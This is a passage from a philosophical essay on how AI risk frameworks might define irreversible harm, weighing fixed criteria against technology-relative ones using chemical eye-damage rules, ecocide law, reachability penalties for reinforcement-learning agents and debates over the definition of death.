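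Things that people value for themselves fall between these extremes. Pols and Romijn cite the Eiffel Tower and the Javan rhinoceros. Builders could put up another tower, and another large herbivore might fill the rhino's place in the ecosystem, but people could reasonably say that neither was a substitute. Sunstein likewise suggests that one way to understand irreversibility is as the loss of something distinctive or even unique. A physical test that uses this standard is coherent, and an AI-assisted attack might well destroy something it covers, such as the only recordings of a dead language. But people value power stations, water plants and payment systems for what they do, and can always build replacements.

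A common complaint is that almost nothing a regulator cares about is physically impossible to reverse. This is largely correct, but it doesn't count against natural-recovery tests or lists, since both can classify harm as irreversible even when people know how to repair it.

Even extinction may not be a clear example of irreversible harm. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) cites de-extinction technologies, whose promoters claim they can reverse it, to illustrate that irreversibility can depend, at least in theory, on what people want and what technology they develop. A defender of the physical test could reply that the laws of nature haven't changed, so if someone revives a species, its extinction was reversible all along. That reply keeps the criterion fixed, but regulators can apply the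 criterion only by relying on current beliefs about what is possible, and those beliefs change.

### Recovery without human help

The most exact natural-recovery test in common use is the eye-damage test in the Globally Harmonized System, the United Nations scheme for classifying chemicals, which the EU has written into its own law. In the traditional version, a laboratory puts the chemical in rabbits' eyes and observes the damage, normally for 21 days. If damage to the cornea, iris or conjunctiva in even one animal has not fully reversed by then, or is not expected to, the chemical goes into the category for irreversible effects. If all the damage heals in time, the chemical generally counts as an irritant.

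The classification stays the same even though surgeons have been transplanting corneas for more than a century, and even if the rabbit's eye would have healed on the thirtieth day. The category therefore includes some injuries that most people would call reversible. This seems reasonable given what the classification is for. A worker deciding whether to put on goggles gains little from knowing that a transplant might restore her sight, and she may live far from a hospital that could do one.

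*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might lead to a permanent catastrophe, sets a stricter rule for using the word "irreversible". Assessors who measure whether something recovers by a certain time should report a failure as "not recovered" by that time. If they call a loss irreversible, they need to explain why realistic routes to restoration would remain unavailable. By this standard, eye damage that persists after 21 days is accurately described as "not healed after 21 days", while calling it "irreversible" claims too much. Manufacturers already avoid the problem on their labels, where the standard warning is "Causes serious eye damage". People who write AI thresholds could also state the recovery period without calling the harm irreversible, and their criterion would be just as fixed.

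A more worrying problem is that a rule-writer may base the period on what repair can currently do. Suppose a rule classifies damage to a substation as irreversible if replacing it takes more than two years. Whoever chose two years presumably knew how long manufacturers take, and would have chosen a shorter period if delivery usually took two months. The criterion then stays fixed only until somebody revises it to follow technology. The 21-day period does not seem to have this weakness, because it fits the way an untreated eye heals, and a better surgical technique would give nobody a reason to shorten it.

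Climate scientists have tried two ways of setting how long recovery must take for a change to count as irreversible. Buhr and colleagues reproduce the definitions used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. In the IPCC's fifth assessment, a change was irreversible if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the system had taken to reach its changed state, though the scientists added that they were interested in timescales of centuries to millennia. Comparing recovery time with the speed of the damage has the advantage of not depending on repair technology, but it would be a bad rule for sudden harms. A bone breaks in a fraction of a second and takes weeks to heal, so every fracture would count as irreversible.

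The IPCC's sixth assessment compares the time natural recovery takes with "the time scale of interest", which someone has to choose. Buhr and colleagues found that two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguished a political time horizon of less than 100 years from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The loss of an ice sheet that would regrow in 5,000 years is irreversible over a century but reversible over 10,000 years. People who disagree about which horizon to use are disagreeing about how much the distant future matters, and neither side's choice depends on anyone's ability to rebuild an ice sheet.

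A natural-recovery test can withstand the objection about time limits, as long as the rule-writer chooses the period for reasons unrelated to repair. The objection does not apply to a test of physical impossibility, which has no time limit. It defeats any list entry that includes a lead time, but not entries that only describe an event.

### Ecocide and environmental crime

The Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021) proposes making ecocide a crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. The panel of twelve lawyers who drafted the proposal defined the crime as unlawful or wanton acts by someone who knows that the acts will probably cause severe environmental damage that is also widespread or long-term. Damage is long-term if it is irreversible or "cannot be redressed through natural recovery within a reasonable period of time".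 The panel preferred not to specify how long a reasonable period is.

Because the definition refers to "natural" recovery, polluters get no credit for a possible clean-up. If a mining company poisoned a river that would take sixty years to recover by itself, the damage would probably still count as long-term even if contractors could dredge the river clean in two. The panel also avoided the main weakness of requiring physical impossibility, because a prosecutor who cannot show that damage is irreversible can instead show that natural recovery would be slow.

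The panel considered set periods. One existing treaty on environmental warfare uses a similar term that officials have interpreted as several months or a season, while the background materials to another suggest decades. The panel considered the shorter period likely too short, the longer one potentially too long, and both "somewhat arbitrary". What counts as a reasonable period would therefore depend on the circumstances, which again makes the ability to repair the damage relevant. A judge might consider sixty years unreasonable because the damage could have been repaired in two, while a judge in an earlier century, when nobody could dredge a river that thoroughly, might have accepted a longer period.

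The EU's Environmental Crime Directive (Directive 2024/1203) has a similar structure but provides less support for fixed criteria. It requires heavier maximum penalties where certain offences cause widespread and substantial damage that is either irreversible or long-lasting. It does not define "irreversible" or "long-lasting", and its wording for these offences does not mention natural recovery. A national court could therefore decide that damage isn't long-lasting if a company can clean it up quickly. The Directive also allows a lighter sentence when an offender restores the environment, so repair can affect the sentence even if a court ignores it when classifying the damage.

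### Lists of facts

Of the three kinds of fixed criterion, only lists work well for infrastructure. A list can include a destroyed substation and leave out a blown fuse, a distinction that criteria based on physics or natural recovery can't make. A list entry also needs no time limit if it only describes an event, such as the loss of every copy of a civil register.

A list of irreversible harms includes only those that somebody thought of beforehand. One written in 2015 probably wouldn't have included the theft of a language model's weights. Like a dated baseline, a list also keeps harms whose repair has become routine. Neither problem can be fixed unless somebody revises the list. Tests of physical impossibility and natural recovery avoid the first problem, since anyone can apply them to a harm that nobody foresaw.

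Broader entries last longer but are less definite. Khan and Prithula classify whole kinds of harm, so they have to qualify their classifications. They rate ecological harm as "often irreversible" and describe ecosystem collapse, extinction and climate shifts as "typically irreversible or generational". A company that consults the list to find out whether a particular harm is irreversible still has to decide whether its own case is typical.

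### Knowing the answer in advance

The best reason to accept these defects is that a risk threshold applies before any harm has occurred. A developer that publishes a model's weights in 2026 may be creating a danger that lasts into the 2030s. Under a technology-relative criterion, the developer would have to forecast what harm engineers and doctors will be able to repair by then. With a fixed list, it only has to estimate whether the listed events will happen, though that is already difficult.

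The ecocide panel's definition must also be applied before the outcome is known. The offence depends on what someone knows when they act, so prosecutors would not have to wait for the "reasonable period" for natural recovery to pass. A mining director can ask ecologists today how long a river takes to recover by itself, but nobody can tell her what dredging will cost in 2050.

A rule that ignores repair can still be unpredictable. According to a critique on the ICC Forum, a website about international criminal law, the ecocide definition is too vague for the Rome Statute's strict standards of legality, and "long-term" is one of the terms that lack an objective boundary. The eye rule and the ecocide definition both rely on natural recovery, but only the eye rule has a number that a company can plan around. The panel avoided setting an arbitrary period, which made the required period hard to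 predict. A fixed period, even an arbitrary one, is probably better for a reporting duty or a safety framework, because companies need to write procedures and train staff.

### Getting the same answer twice

Two assessors are more likely to agree on whether a harm is irreversible when the rule specifies the means of restoration, the deadline and the standard for success. Buhr and colleagues examined 91 environmental research articles in which "irreversible" or "reversible" played a substantial part, and 74.7% gave no definition. They also note that researchers may think in centuries while ecosystem managers think in years or decades. Without a fixed deadline, a researcher and a manager could therefore disagree about whether damage to a lake is irreversible, even if they agree on all the facts about the lake.

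With a fixed criterion, most of the remaining disagreement is about measurement. For example, two technicians may grade a cloudy cornea differently, but a third can check their grades by examining the same eye.

Ruhl would probably find any sharp cut-off artificial, because he treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. For him, the degree depends on how hard it is to return a system to roughly its old course, which he thinks may sometimes take more effort than a society can manage. This describes damage well, but a two-day reporting deadline either applies or doesn't, so somebody has to draw a line. Buhr and colleagues add that in environmental research the word "irreversibility" is usually evaluative as well as descriptive, much as Manson's distinction would suggest. A fixed criterion still involves a value judgement, but the people who write the rule make it once, in public, so companies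 don't have to make it again after every incident.

The same reasoning applies to damage in different places. Pols and Romijn defend a relational criterion, under which a change is irreversible for a particular party. For example, large-scale deforestation can be irreversible for a local community even though a coordinated international effort could address it. Suppose attackers use the same AI model to destroy identical transformers in two countries. One has spares in a warehouse, and the other has neither spares nor the money to buy them. On a relational view, the loss might be irreversible only in the poorer country.

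That may be the right thing to say to the people who live there, but it is much less useful to a developer who has to decide whether to release the model without knowing where anyone will misuse it. The developer would have to choose which country's repair crews to base the assessment on, and if it chose the best-equipped ones, the assessment would leave out harm to poorer countries. A fixed criterion gives both transformers the same classification. It does not show which country suffers more, so a regulator who cares about that, as most should, would need a separate measure, such as how many people lose power and for how long.

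### Promised cures

A developer benefits if its product's harms count as reversible, and it often knows more than the regulator about what technology will soon be able to repair. Before building the model in the earlier example, which designs vaccines within a day, a company could cite it to argue that the harm from any virus its current model might help someone make will soon be remediable. If expected remedies count, this argument lowers the severity of the risk before anyone has made a vaccine. Under a fixed criterion, the argument would not change the severity. Article 7 of the AI Act already rules out such arguments for harm to health when the Commission decides which uses are high-risk.

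Similar arguments have come up over the environment. Buhr and colleagues warn that people may justify action or inaction by claiming that damaged ecosystems can be repaired, and that such claims can override the scientific evidence. They also describe calls to cut emissions now instead of relying on carbon dioxide removal to reverse climate change later, because there is no robust evidence that removal would work. These examples show that people are tempted to rely on promises of repair, though not how often such promises have weakened a rule. One reason *Irreversible loss* gives for avoiding irreversible losses is to keep options open in an uncertain future, and a cure that nobody has made does not yet count as one of those options.

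This argument is weaker against a technology-relative criterion that counts only remedies in use on the day of assessment, because that criterion would also exclude the vaccine that the next model is supposed to design. The company could still exaggerate what existing remedies can do, for example by citing a vaccine stockpile that nobody has tested against the new strain, and the regulator would have to find the flaw. A fixed criterion leaves nothing to exaggerate at that stage. Companies would instead lobby earlier, to keep an entry off the list or lengthen the period for natural recovery. They may not know then which of their future models the rule will affect, and their opponents have a chance to reply.

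## The case for technology-relative criteria

A technology-relative criterion can take account of a vaccine that is already in a warehouse while excluding vaccines that are only promised, and people who favour such criteria think this is correct. They see a threshold as a guide to decisions, such as whether to release a model or which safeguards to add. The relevant fact about a harm for those decisions is whether anyone will be able to repair it.

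Suppose attackers encrypt a country's land register and destroy the backups. It is physically possible to guess the key, so the loss counts as reversible under a test of physical impossibility, even though guessing might take longer than the age of the universe. Now suppose researchers find a flaw in the encryption and publish a program that recovers the files in an afternoon. The loss still counts as irreversible under a fixed list that includes encrypted registers, so a developer that follows the list may spend heavily to prevent a harm that any registry office can repair with the program.

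Sunstein describes an approach to irreversibility based on option value, the value of keeping choices open when the future is uncertain. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the option of withdrawing the model, but the value of that option depends on what else people could do to limit harm. If software makers could patch any flaw within an hour, the developer would lose less by publishing a model that is good at finding flaws.

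Technology-relative criteria also give developers an incentive to make harm easier to repair. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks using tools such as email and databases. They classify an action as irreversible if nobody can compensate for it or if compensation would cost too much. They argue that better planning cannot help once an agent has taken such an action, and that the only way to reduce these costs is to change the tools or the order of the work, for example by adding a way to cancel a payment. Similarly, a utility that buys a spare transformer makes the loss of a substation less serious. A developer could help pay for spares and get credit for it under a technology-relative criterion, but not under a fixed list that includes "destroyed substation".

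### Whose technology counts

A criterion that refers to "the means available" has to specify who must have them. A remedy might be known to someone, on sale, affordable, accessible to the victims, or held by the developer whose model caused the damage. OpenAI's "feasible measures" could refer to almost any of these.

Suppose in 2027 an attacker uses a company's AI agent to change 200,000 entries in a small country's land register, a few at a time, until every backup contains the false entries. The loss counts as reversible if someone could, within a year, produce a register that courts can rely on.

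That same year, a university team shows that software can reconstruct such registers from old deeds and tax bills. In 2029 a firm starts selling the software for $300 million per register. By 2031 the price is $10 million, which the government could pay, but the software can't read the country's script until 2033. Meanwhile the developer has a log of every change its agent made and could use it to reverse the changes in a week, but it tells nobody about the log and deletes it in 2028.

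| Remedies that count | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to anyone | Reversible | Reversible | Reversible | Reversible |
| On sale | Irreversible | Reversible | Reversible | Reversible |
| On sale for $20 million or less | Irreversible | Irreversible | Reversible | Reversible |
| Within the victims' reach | Irreversible | Irreversible | Irreversible | Reversible |
| Held by the developer | Reversible | Irreversible | Irreversible | Irreversible |

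The broadest version fits the case for technology-relative criteria worst, because it classifies the loss as reversible during the six years when families cannot prove that they own their homes. The neurologist James Bernat uses a similarly broad standard, "any known technology", in defining death. The version based on which remedies the victims can get fits best, because the case rests on the point that a remedy nobody can give the victims doesn't help them.

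The developer's own means matter more when the decision is whether an agent may act without asking. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of agent action, from no effect to irreversible, and base the class on the authority and recovery tools of the party the agent acts for. An action counts as exactly restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the party can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. The developer's log satisfies the first condition. The second probably fails because a software company has no authority to rewrite a government's register, and the third fails as soon as a bank lends money against a false entry.

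A copy of the earlier state does not always make repair possible either. Waghmare and Sufi had a second writer edit text files after an agent had changed them, then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the saved file erased the second writer's work every time. A procedure that merged the versions kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. A government that restored its register from a 2026 backup would likewise delete every genuine sale since then. The restoration standard therefore needs to cover legitimate changes made after the damage as well as the original records.

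A rule-writer who sets a limit on what counts as "affordable" also has to decide whether it applies to the best-case or the worst-case cost. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, define reversibility within a budget *k*. In their example, a shopping agent has placed an order and has to get the item back in its cart. If the item has already shipped, returning it costs 10 units, and finding it again and adding it to the cart cost one unit each, for a total of 12 if all goes well. But the item may sell out each time the agent tries to add it, which forces another search, so no finite budget guarantees success. Similarly, reconstructing a land register might cost $10 million if most of the paper deeds survive and far more if they don't. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent may need human approval for an action whose worst-case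 cost has no acceptable limit.

### Reachability in a small grid

Reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error with rewards, has an exact counterpart to the technology-relative criterion. A state is a complete description of the software's surroundings, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A change from state *x* to state *y* is irreversible if no available policy leads from *y* back to *x*.

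Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use this idea to discourage agents from doing unnecessary damage. In its simplest form, the reachability of *y* from *x* is the highest probability of ever getting there that any policy achieves:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over policies π of P(an agent following π from *x* eventually reaches *y*)

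A change from *x* to *y* is then irreversible when *R*(*y*; *x*) = 0.

One way to use this is to penalize the agent by 1 − *R*(*s*; *b*), where *s* is the current state and *b* is a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. But any irreversible change then receives the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures how many states the agent can no longer reach. With *n* possible states, the penalty is

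*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/*n*) × the sum, over every state *z*, of max(*R*(*b*; *z*) − *R*(*s*; *z*), 0)

In a simple example, a robot is on square 1 of a corridor four squares long, and a box is on square 2. The robot can step left or right and push the box, but it cannot pull the box or climb over it. Since the robot is always to the left of the box, there are six possible states. The table uses the starting position as the baseline.

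| Robot and box | States the robot can still reach | Simple penalty | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares 1 and 2 (no push) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Squares 2 and 3 (one push) | 5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Squares 3 and 4 (two pushes) | 3 | 1 | 3/6 |

After one push, the only state the robot can no longer reach is the starting position. After two, the box is against the wall, and the robot can no longer reach any of the three states in which the box is on square 2 or 3. The simple penalty is the same in both cases.

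Krakovna and colleagues found that this difference changed what agents learned. In one grid, the shortest route to a goal pushed a box into a corner permanently, while a slightly longer route left it where the agent could still move it. Agents trained with the simple penalty took the short route, while those trained with relative reachability learned the longer one. The grids were tiny, and the exact calculation is impractical in much more complex environments because it compares every pair of states. It also gives every state equal weight, though people care much more about some than others. Later researchers have generalized the method, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on one of its successors.

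If the robot also has a gripper and can pull the box, it can get from any of the six states to any other, and every penalty in the table falls to zero. More generally, adding an action leaves every old policy available, so *R*(*y*; *x*), which is a maximum over policies, can rise but not fall. Enlarging the action set can therefore shrink the set of irreversible changes but cannot add to it.

This result is based on comparing the same changes before and after the new tool arrives. A new tool can also make new kinds of damage possible. For example, a robot given a hammer could smash the box. AI is likely to give engineers better ways to repair systems and attackers better ways to wreck them.

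The relative reachability penalty can also rise when tools improve. Suppose a hoist can lift the box onto a shelf, but only from square 2, and count the box on the shelf as a seventh state. Without the hoist, one push has a penalty of 1/7, because the robot loses only the starting position. With the hoist, the penalty is 2/7, because the push also puts the shelf out of reach. Better tools can therefore make a harm count as worse if a regulator grades harms by how many options they remove, but never if the regulator only asks whether the harm can be undone.

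Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested how much it matters whether an agent can recover, using pairs of simulated tasks with the same layout. In one pair, a trap pulled a robot inward. The pull exceeded the robot's maximum force in the first task and was 80% of it in the second. At the largest trap size, robots trained without outside help got stuck in nearly every trial of the first task and in none of the second. Another pair used a robot arm that sometimes pushed objects off a table. In one version, a tray within the arm's reach made those falls recoverable.

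Agents that the experimenters reset after each attempt kept learning, even in the tasks where the agents could not undo what they had done. The arm could not reach the fallen object, but the experimenters could put it back. Even in a simulation, whether an outcome is irreversible depends on whose actions are counted.

Whether a change counts as reversible also depends on how long the way back takes. Under the simple definition of reachability, a route back that takes a million steps counts the same as one that takes two. Krakovna and colleagues also use a version that multiplies the value by 0.99 for each step, so a two-step route scores about 0.98 and a 200-step route about 0.13. *Learning to Undo* (2025) counts a change as reversible only if the agent gets back within a fixed number of steps.

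### Functional equivalence and realistic routes

Two 2026 preprints apply similar ideas to harm from AI. Neither contains the kind of proof possible for a robot in a corridor, because nobody can list every state of a society.

Duseja (2026), in *Beyond Remediation*, calls harm "effectively irreversible" when restoring functional equivalence is not feasible within "governance-relevant time horizons". In the terms used here, *S* is an equivalent function, *T* is a period that matters to regulators, and "feasible" covers both *A* and *C*. The definition does not specify a number of years, so an official who plans for a five-year parliament and one who plans for thirty years could classify the same harm differently.

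Duseja uses the classification to choose a response. Ordinary remedies apply to reversible harm, strict liability to irreversible local harm, and precautionary design rules to irreversible harm that affects a whole system. Job losses caused by an AI product working as intended fall under economic policy instead. Suppose a chatbot invents a criminal record for a teacher and local employers read about it. The company can delete the text, but functional equivalence requires that she can find work as easily as before. If no correction will reach those employers in time, the harm is effectively irreversible and strict liability applies, so the company pays even if it was not careless. If search engines could one day attach a correction to every copy of the claim, the same kind of case might need only ordinary remedies.

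*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* deals with much larger losses: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. It requires anyone who calls a loss irreversible to explain why realistic routes to restoration would stay closed. Restoration means regaining enough capacity for a viable future, not rebuilding today's institutions. A low estimated chance of recovery is not enough to show that recovery is impossible.

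Suppose a war destroys every advanced chip factory. An assessor who says rebuilding will take forty years has described a long delay. To call the loss irreversible, the assessor would have to explain what prevents rebuilding, for example that everyone who understood the machines is dead and no documents survive. This requirement is useful because it replaces a vague claim about permanence with specific claims that engineers can check.

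The same preprint separates the probability of a catastrophe, *p*, from the probability that humanity avoids a permanent loss after one, *Q*. The risk of a permanent loss through catastrophe is then *p*(1 − *Q*). If *p* is 10% and *Q* is 50%, the risk is 5%. Suppose new safeguards prevent most of the recoverable catastrophes and a few of the others, so that *p* falls to 5% and *Q* to 20%. The risk falls to 4%, but a regulator who looked only at *Q* would conclude that the safeguards had made things worse.

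The two preprints treat time differently. Damage that takes eighty years to repair would probably be effectively irreversible for Duseja, but it would be recoverable under the other analysis, where the test is whether restoration will ever be realistic. That test covers remedies that people may develop later, so it is broader than a criterion based on the means available at the time of assessment. It is also much harder to apply, because the assessor has to rule out future remedies as well as present ones.

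Better technology can even make a loss harder to reverse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), also a preprint, proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which institutions cannot rebuild lost human expertise through normal processes. The threshold depends partly on how fast AI improves, because retraining people competes for money with ever better machines. This is consistent with the result about action sets, because a tax office that has dismissed its last experienced inspector has lost some means of repair while gaining others. However, if the office could still afford to train new inspectors but buys software instead, the loss is permanent rather than irreversible.

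### The same damage in two countries

If irreversibility depends on the victims' means, the loss of identical transformers is irreversible in a country without spares but reversible in a country that has them. This looks arbitrary, but a defender would answer that the harm is people going without power, and that two years without power is a different harm from a week. A test that separates the two countries is also more useful to officials deciding where to send spare parts.

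Small differences in tools can also change whether a loss is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into simple web forms, closed the browser tabs without saving, and reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored the text, but Safari did not. The browsers' settings and the test methods also differed, so the browsers alone may not explain the result. Still, someone who knew only that a person had closed a tab could not have said whether the text was lost.

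The defender's answer is weaker for decisions about releasing a model, because the developer doesn't know which country attackers will choose. Counting any remedy known anywhere would give both countries the same classification, but it would ignore people with no access to the remedy. Judging by the least-equipped country that attackers might plausibly target would also give a single classification and would protect those people. But some country always lacks spares, so most serious damage to infrastructure would count as irreversible.

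I expect most people would accept that drawback for a model whose weights anyone can download, since attackers can use it against any country. The choice is harder for a hosted product, because a company could avoid a strict threshold by refusing to serve poor countries, which would then lose the product's benefits. Donors could reduce the problem by keeping a shared stock of transformers, and a criterion based on what victims can obtain would count that stock.

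### Disagreement about what is feasible

Assessors may agree on every fact about the damage and still disagree about whether anyone can repair it. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry that classifies 536 tools for AI agents by how far their effects can be undone. One of them then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The reviewer mostly approved ratings that an AI system had suggested, so the comparison does not show how often independent experts would disagree. Even so, a match rate of about half is low for a classification meant to guide decisions.

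Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could perform the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change. These are partly disagreements about *A* and *S*, and a rule-writer can reduce them by specifying both. The remaining differences are about evidence, and a test can sometimes settle them. The registry listed saving a version of a program in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, as fully restorable. Waghmare and Sufi ran the documented undo command and found that it lost information about any merge in progress. A land registry could run a similar test by restoring its records from backup once a year and timing the work.

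The harms that matter most are the hardest to test. For example, nobody can rehearse stopping an engineered pandemic at full scale. Tests can be inconclusive even in a simulator. Shaik and Venkataraman classify a state as irreversible when a search for a way back fails, but a better search might have found one. With so little evidence, a company can also choose the forecast that suits it.

The burden of proof could fall on whoever claims that a remedy exists. Waghmare and Sufi treat an unrecognized action as irreversible by default, and an action loses any lower classification that depended on a saved copy of the earlier state if the system fails to make that copy beforehand. A risk threshold could likewise count harm as irreversible until someone has identified the people who would repair it, the time and money they need, and a test in which they succeeded. That would work well for registers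 and substations, but nobody could cite a successful test for a new kind of harm. Assessors would still have to decide how much weight to give partial evidence, such as emergency exercises and recoveries from similar disasters.

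## Whether death depends on the technology available

Doctors have long faced a similar problem of evidence, because they have to declare patients dead before anyone can prove that no treatment could bring them back. Philosophers disagree about whether a better treatment would only give doctors another way to save people or would also change who counts as dead.

American law on death is based on the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model statute from about 1980 that more than 40 states have adopted (Molina Pérez, *Brain death debates*, 2022). Under the Act, a person is dead after the "irreversible cessation" of either circulation and breathing or all brain function, including that of the brain stem. The brain criterion covers patients whose brains have stopped working while a ventilator keeps their blood oxygenated and their hearts beating. The Act does not define "irreversible". McGee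 and Gardiner, a lawyer and an intensive-care doctor, observe that people used "permanent" and "irreversible" interchangeably when doctors first proposed the brain criterion. "Irreversible" may have become the legal term only by chance.

### Three readings of "irreversible"

Suppose a woman's heart stops. On an absolute reading, she is dead only when no technology, present or future, could restore her circulation. On a relative reading, she is dead when current technology cannot restore it. Molina Pérez points out that in the 19th century, before anyone had developed resuscitation, most cardiac arrests were irreversible in this sense. On the permanent reading, she is dead when her heart will not restart by itself and nobody will restart it, even if somebody could.

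The absolute reading is a fixed criterion, and the relative reading depends on the technology available. The permanent reading also depends on what people decide to do, so if two patients have the same injuries and the same equipment available, one can count as dead and the other as alive.

Supporters of the relative reading disagree about which technology counts. The neurologist James Bernat counts any known technology. Den Hartogh (2019), in *When are you dead enough to be a donor?*, counts only the means available. He defines a loss as irreversible if the laws of nature rule out reversing it with those means, given the patient's actual condition. He stresses that this is a claim about the facts, not about anyone's knowledge of them. A doctor can therefore say without contradiction that a loss is irreversible and that she is not completely certain of it.

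Much of the difficulty comes from the different meanings of "cannot". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* gives the example of a patient in cardiac arrest whom doctors might save with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and pumps it back. Doctors might say they "cannot" reverse the arrest because they know that ECMO would not change the outcome. They might also say it for reasons unrelated to the state of the patient's body, because the hospital has no machine or the patient has refused resuscitation.

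### Cole's objection

The philosopher David Cole argues in *The reversibility of death* (1992) that medical definitions of death should not mention irreversibility, because the condition is ambiguous, has unacceptable consequences on every plausible reading, and is not part of the ordinary concept of death. He accuses the people who wrote these definitions of wanting the advantages of two readings. If "irreversible" means that nobody is going to restart the heart, doctors can be certain of it within minutes. If it means that nobody could restart the heart, they have no further duty to try. Cole objects that doctors establish the weaker claim and then act as though they had established the stronger one.

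Lamb (1992) replied in *Reversibility and death* that the medical concept of death as irreversible is correct and does not conflict with ordinary concepts. Gligorov (2020) explains in *Death and Irreversibility* why they might seem to conflict. Stories about people rising from the dead make sense, so reversing death is logically possible. But medicine is concerned with physical possibility, and the relevant biological processes are, at present, physically irreversible. Gligorov (2023) argues in *Is Death Irreversible?* that even the commonsense concept of death depends on biological facts.

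This reply depends on the words "at present". The laws of nature permitted defibrillation in 1850 just as they do now. If death depended on physical possibility alone, a man in 1850 whose heart had stopped a minute earlier would not yet have been dead, even though nobody could have helped him. Gligorov avoids that result by referring to current possibilities, but this makes her criterion technology-relative and so open to Cole's objection that death would depend on circumstances.

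Tomlinson answered Cole differently in *The Irreversibility of Death* (1993), treating "irreversible" as an ethical term, so that a patient can be irreversibly dead even though doctors could still resuscitate him. As Fortunato (2013) summarises the argument in *"Irreversibility" and the Modern Understanding of Death*, what matters is whether the possibility of reversal is ethically significant. If a patient has refused resuscitation and his heart stops, doctors could restart it but should not, and on Tomlinson's view he is dead. Tomlinson also thinks Cole gives too much weight to remote possibilities, and says that someone who worried about every logically possible cure should also be afraid to turn on a light in case the switch is wired to somebody's bathtub.

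That is a fair answer to worries about miracle cures. It is less convincing when there is a defibrillator in the same room, because nobody doubts that reversal is possible and the only question is whether refusing its use can make someone dead.

### Identical bodies

Fortunato compares a patient whose heart stops on an uninhabited island with one whose heart stops in front of a hospital. The comparison can be extended to three women whose hearts stop at the same moment from the same cause. The first is alone on the island. The second is in a hospital, where a team is about to connect her to an ECMO machine. The third is in the next bed, with a machine just as close, but has refused resuscitation in writing. Ten minutes later, all three bodies are in the same physical state. None of the hearts could restart on its own, but ECMO would restore circulation in any of the women.

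| Criterion | On the island | In hospital, treatment coming | In hospital, treatment refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No possible technology could restore circulation | Not dead | Not dead | Not dead |
| No known technology could | Not dead | Not dead | Not dead |
| No technology within reach could | Dead | Not dead | Not dead |
| Circulation will not in fact return | Dead | Not dead | Dead |
| The body cannot restart itself | Dead | Dead | Dead |

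Hershenov (2003), in *The Problematic Role of “Irreversibility” in the Definition of Death*, argues that differences like those in the third and fourth rows reveal a problem with using irreversibility to define death. He says that death is a biological change in an organism, so whether someone is dead should not depend on facts outside the body. If it depended on available technology, a man in a poorly equipped hospital could be dead while another in the same condition at an advanced American clinic was alive.

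If any technology that exists anywhere counts, as in the second row, whether a patient is dead no longer depends on the hospital but still depends on the period. A patient today would count as alive in a condition in which a patient a century ago would have counted as dead. Technology can also disappear. Hershenov imagines people who have been frozen until a cure is found. The last technicians who know the procedure then die without training anyone, and the frozen people change from alive to dead although nothing in their bodies has changed.

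The absolute reading in the first row avoids both problems but has strange results of its own. Suppose hospitals routinely froze patients they could not save. As long as some future technology might revive them, millions of people would stay frozen for centuries without being dead. If biologists later discovered that the laws of nature ruled out reviving them, they would have been dead all along, even though no coroner could have determined this at the time.

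Hershenov prefers the criterion in the last row, which he takes from the philosopher Lawrence Becker. Under this criterion, a person is dead when the relevant organs cannot resume working without outside intervention. His example of someone who is not dead is a sailor who nearly drowns, washes up on a beach and starts breathing again without help. The criterion implies that paramedics bring people back from the dead every day, some of them more than once. Hershenov accepts this as less strange than the alternatives.

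Many people will find it hard to accept that a man was dead when he needed a defibrillator. It is also hard to keep outside facts out of the criterion completely. The sailor's lungs restart because the sea has thrown him onto a beach, and a sailor in the same physical state who stayed underwater would not have recovered. Hershenov could answer that "cannot restart" means "cannot restart in air, at an ordinary temperature", but someone has to choose those conditions. Finally, a patient with an artificial heart may be awake and talking even though her own heart will never beat again without help. She would be dead under a definition based only on the heart, so Hershenov's condition works better with a definition based on the brain, which he allows.

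Some philosophers accept that whether someone is dead can depend on facts outside the body. According to Fortunato, John Lizza holds that whether a condition is irreversible depends on the state of the body, the available treatment, and individual and social decisions. In *In Defense of Brain Death*, Lizza (2018) argues that biology alone cannot settle the definition of death, because people first have to choose what kind of being they are asking about, and moral and social considerations affect that choice. Legal definitions of death already differ from place to place. Doctors in California declared Jahi McMath dead in 2013 because her brain had stopped working, and she was declared dead again in New Jersey in 2018, on circulatory grounds. Hershenov could reply that the two states had different laws, but McMath died only once.

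### Death as the loss of information

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a fixed criterion for death that does not depend on the technology available. Under this information-theoretic criterion, a person is dead when the brain structures that hold their memories and personality are so badly damaged that nobody could work out, even in principle, how those structures were arranged. A stopped heart or a brain that no longer works is not enough to meet the criterion.

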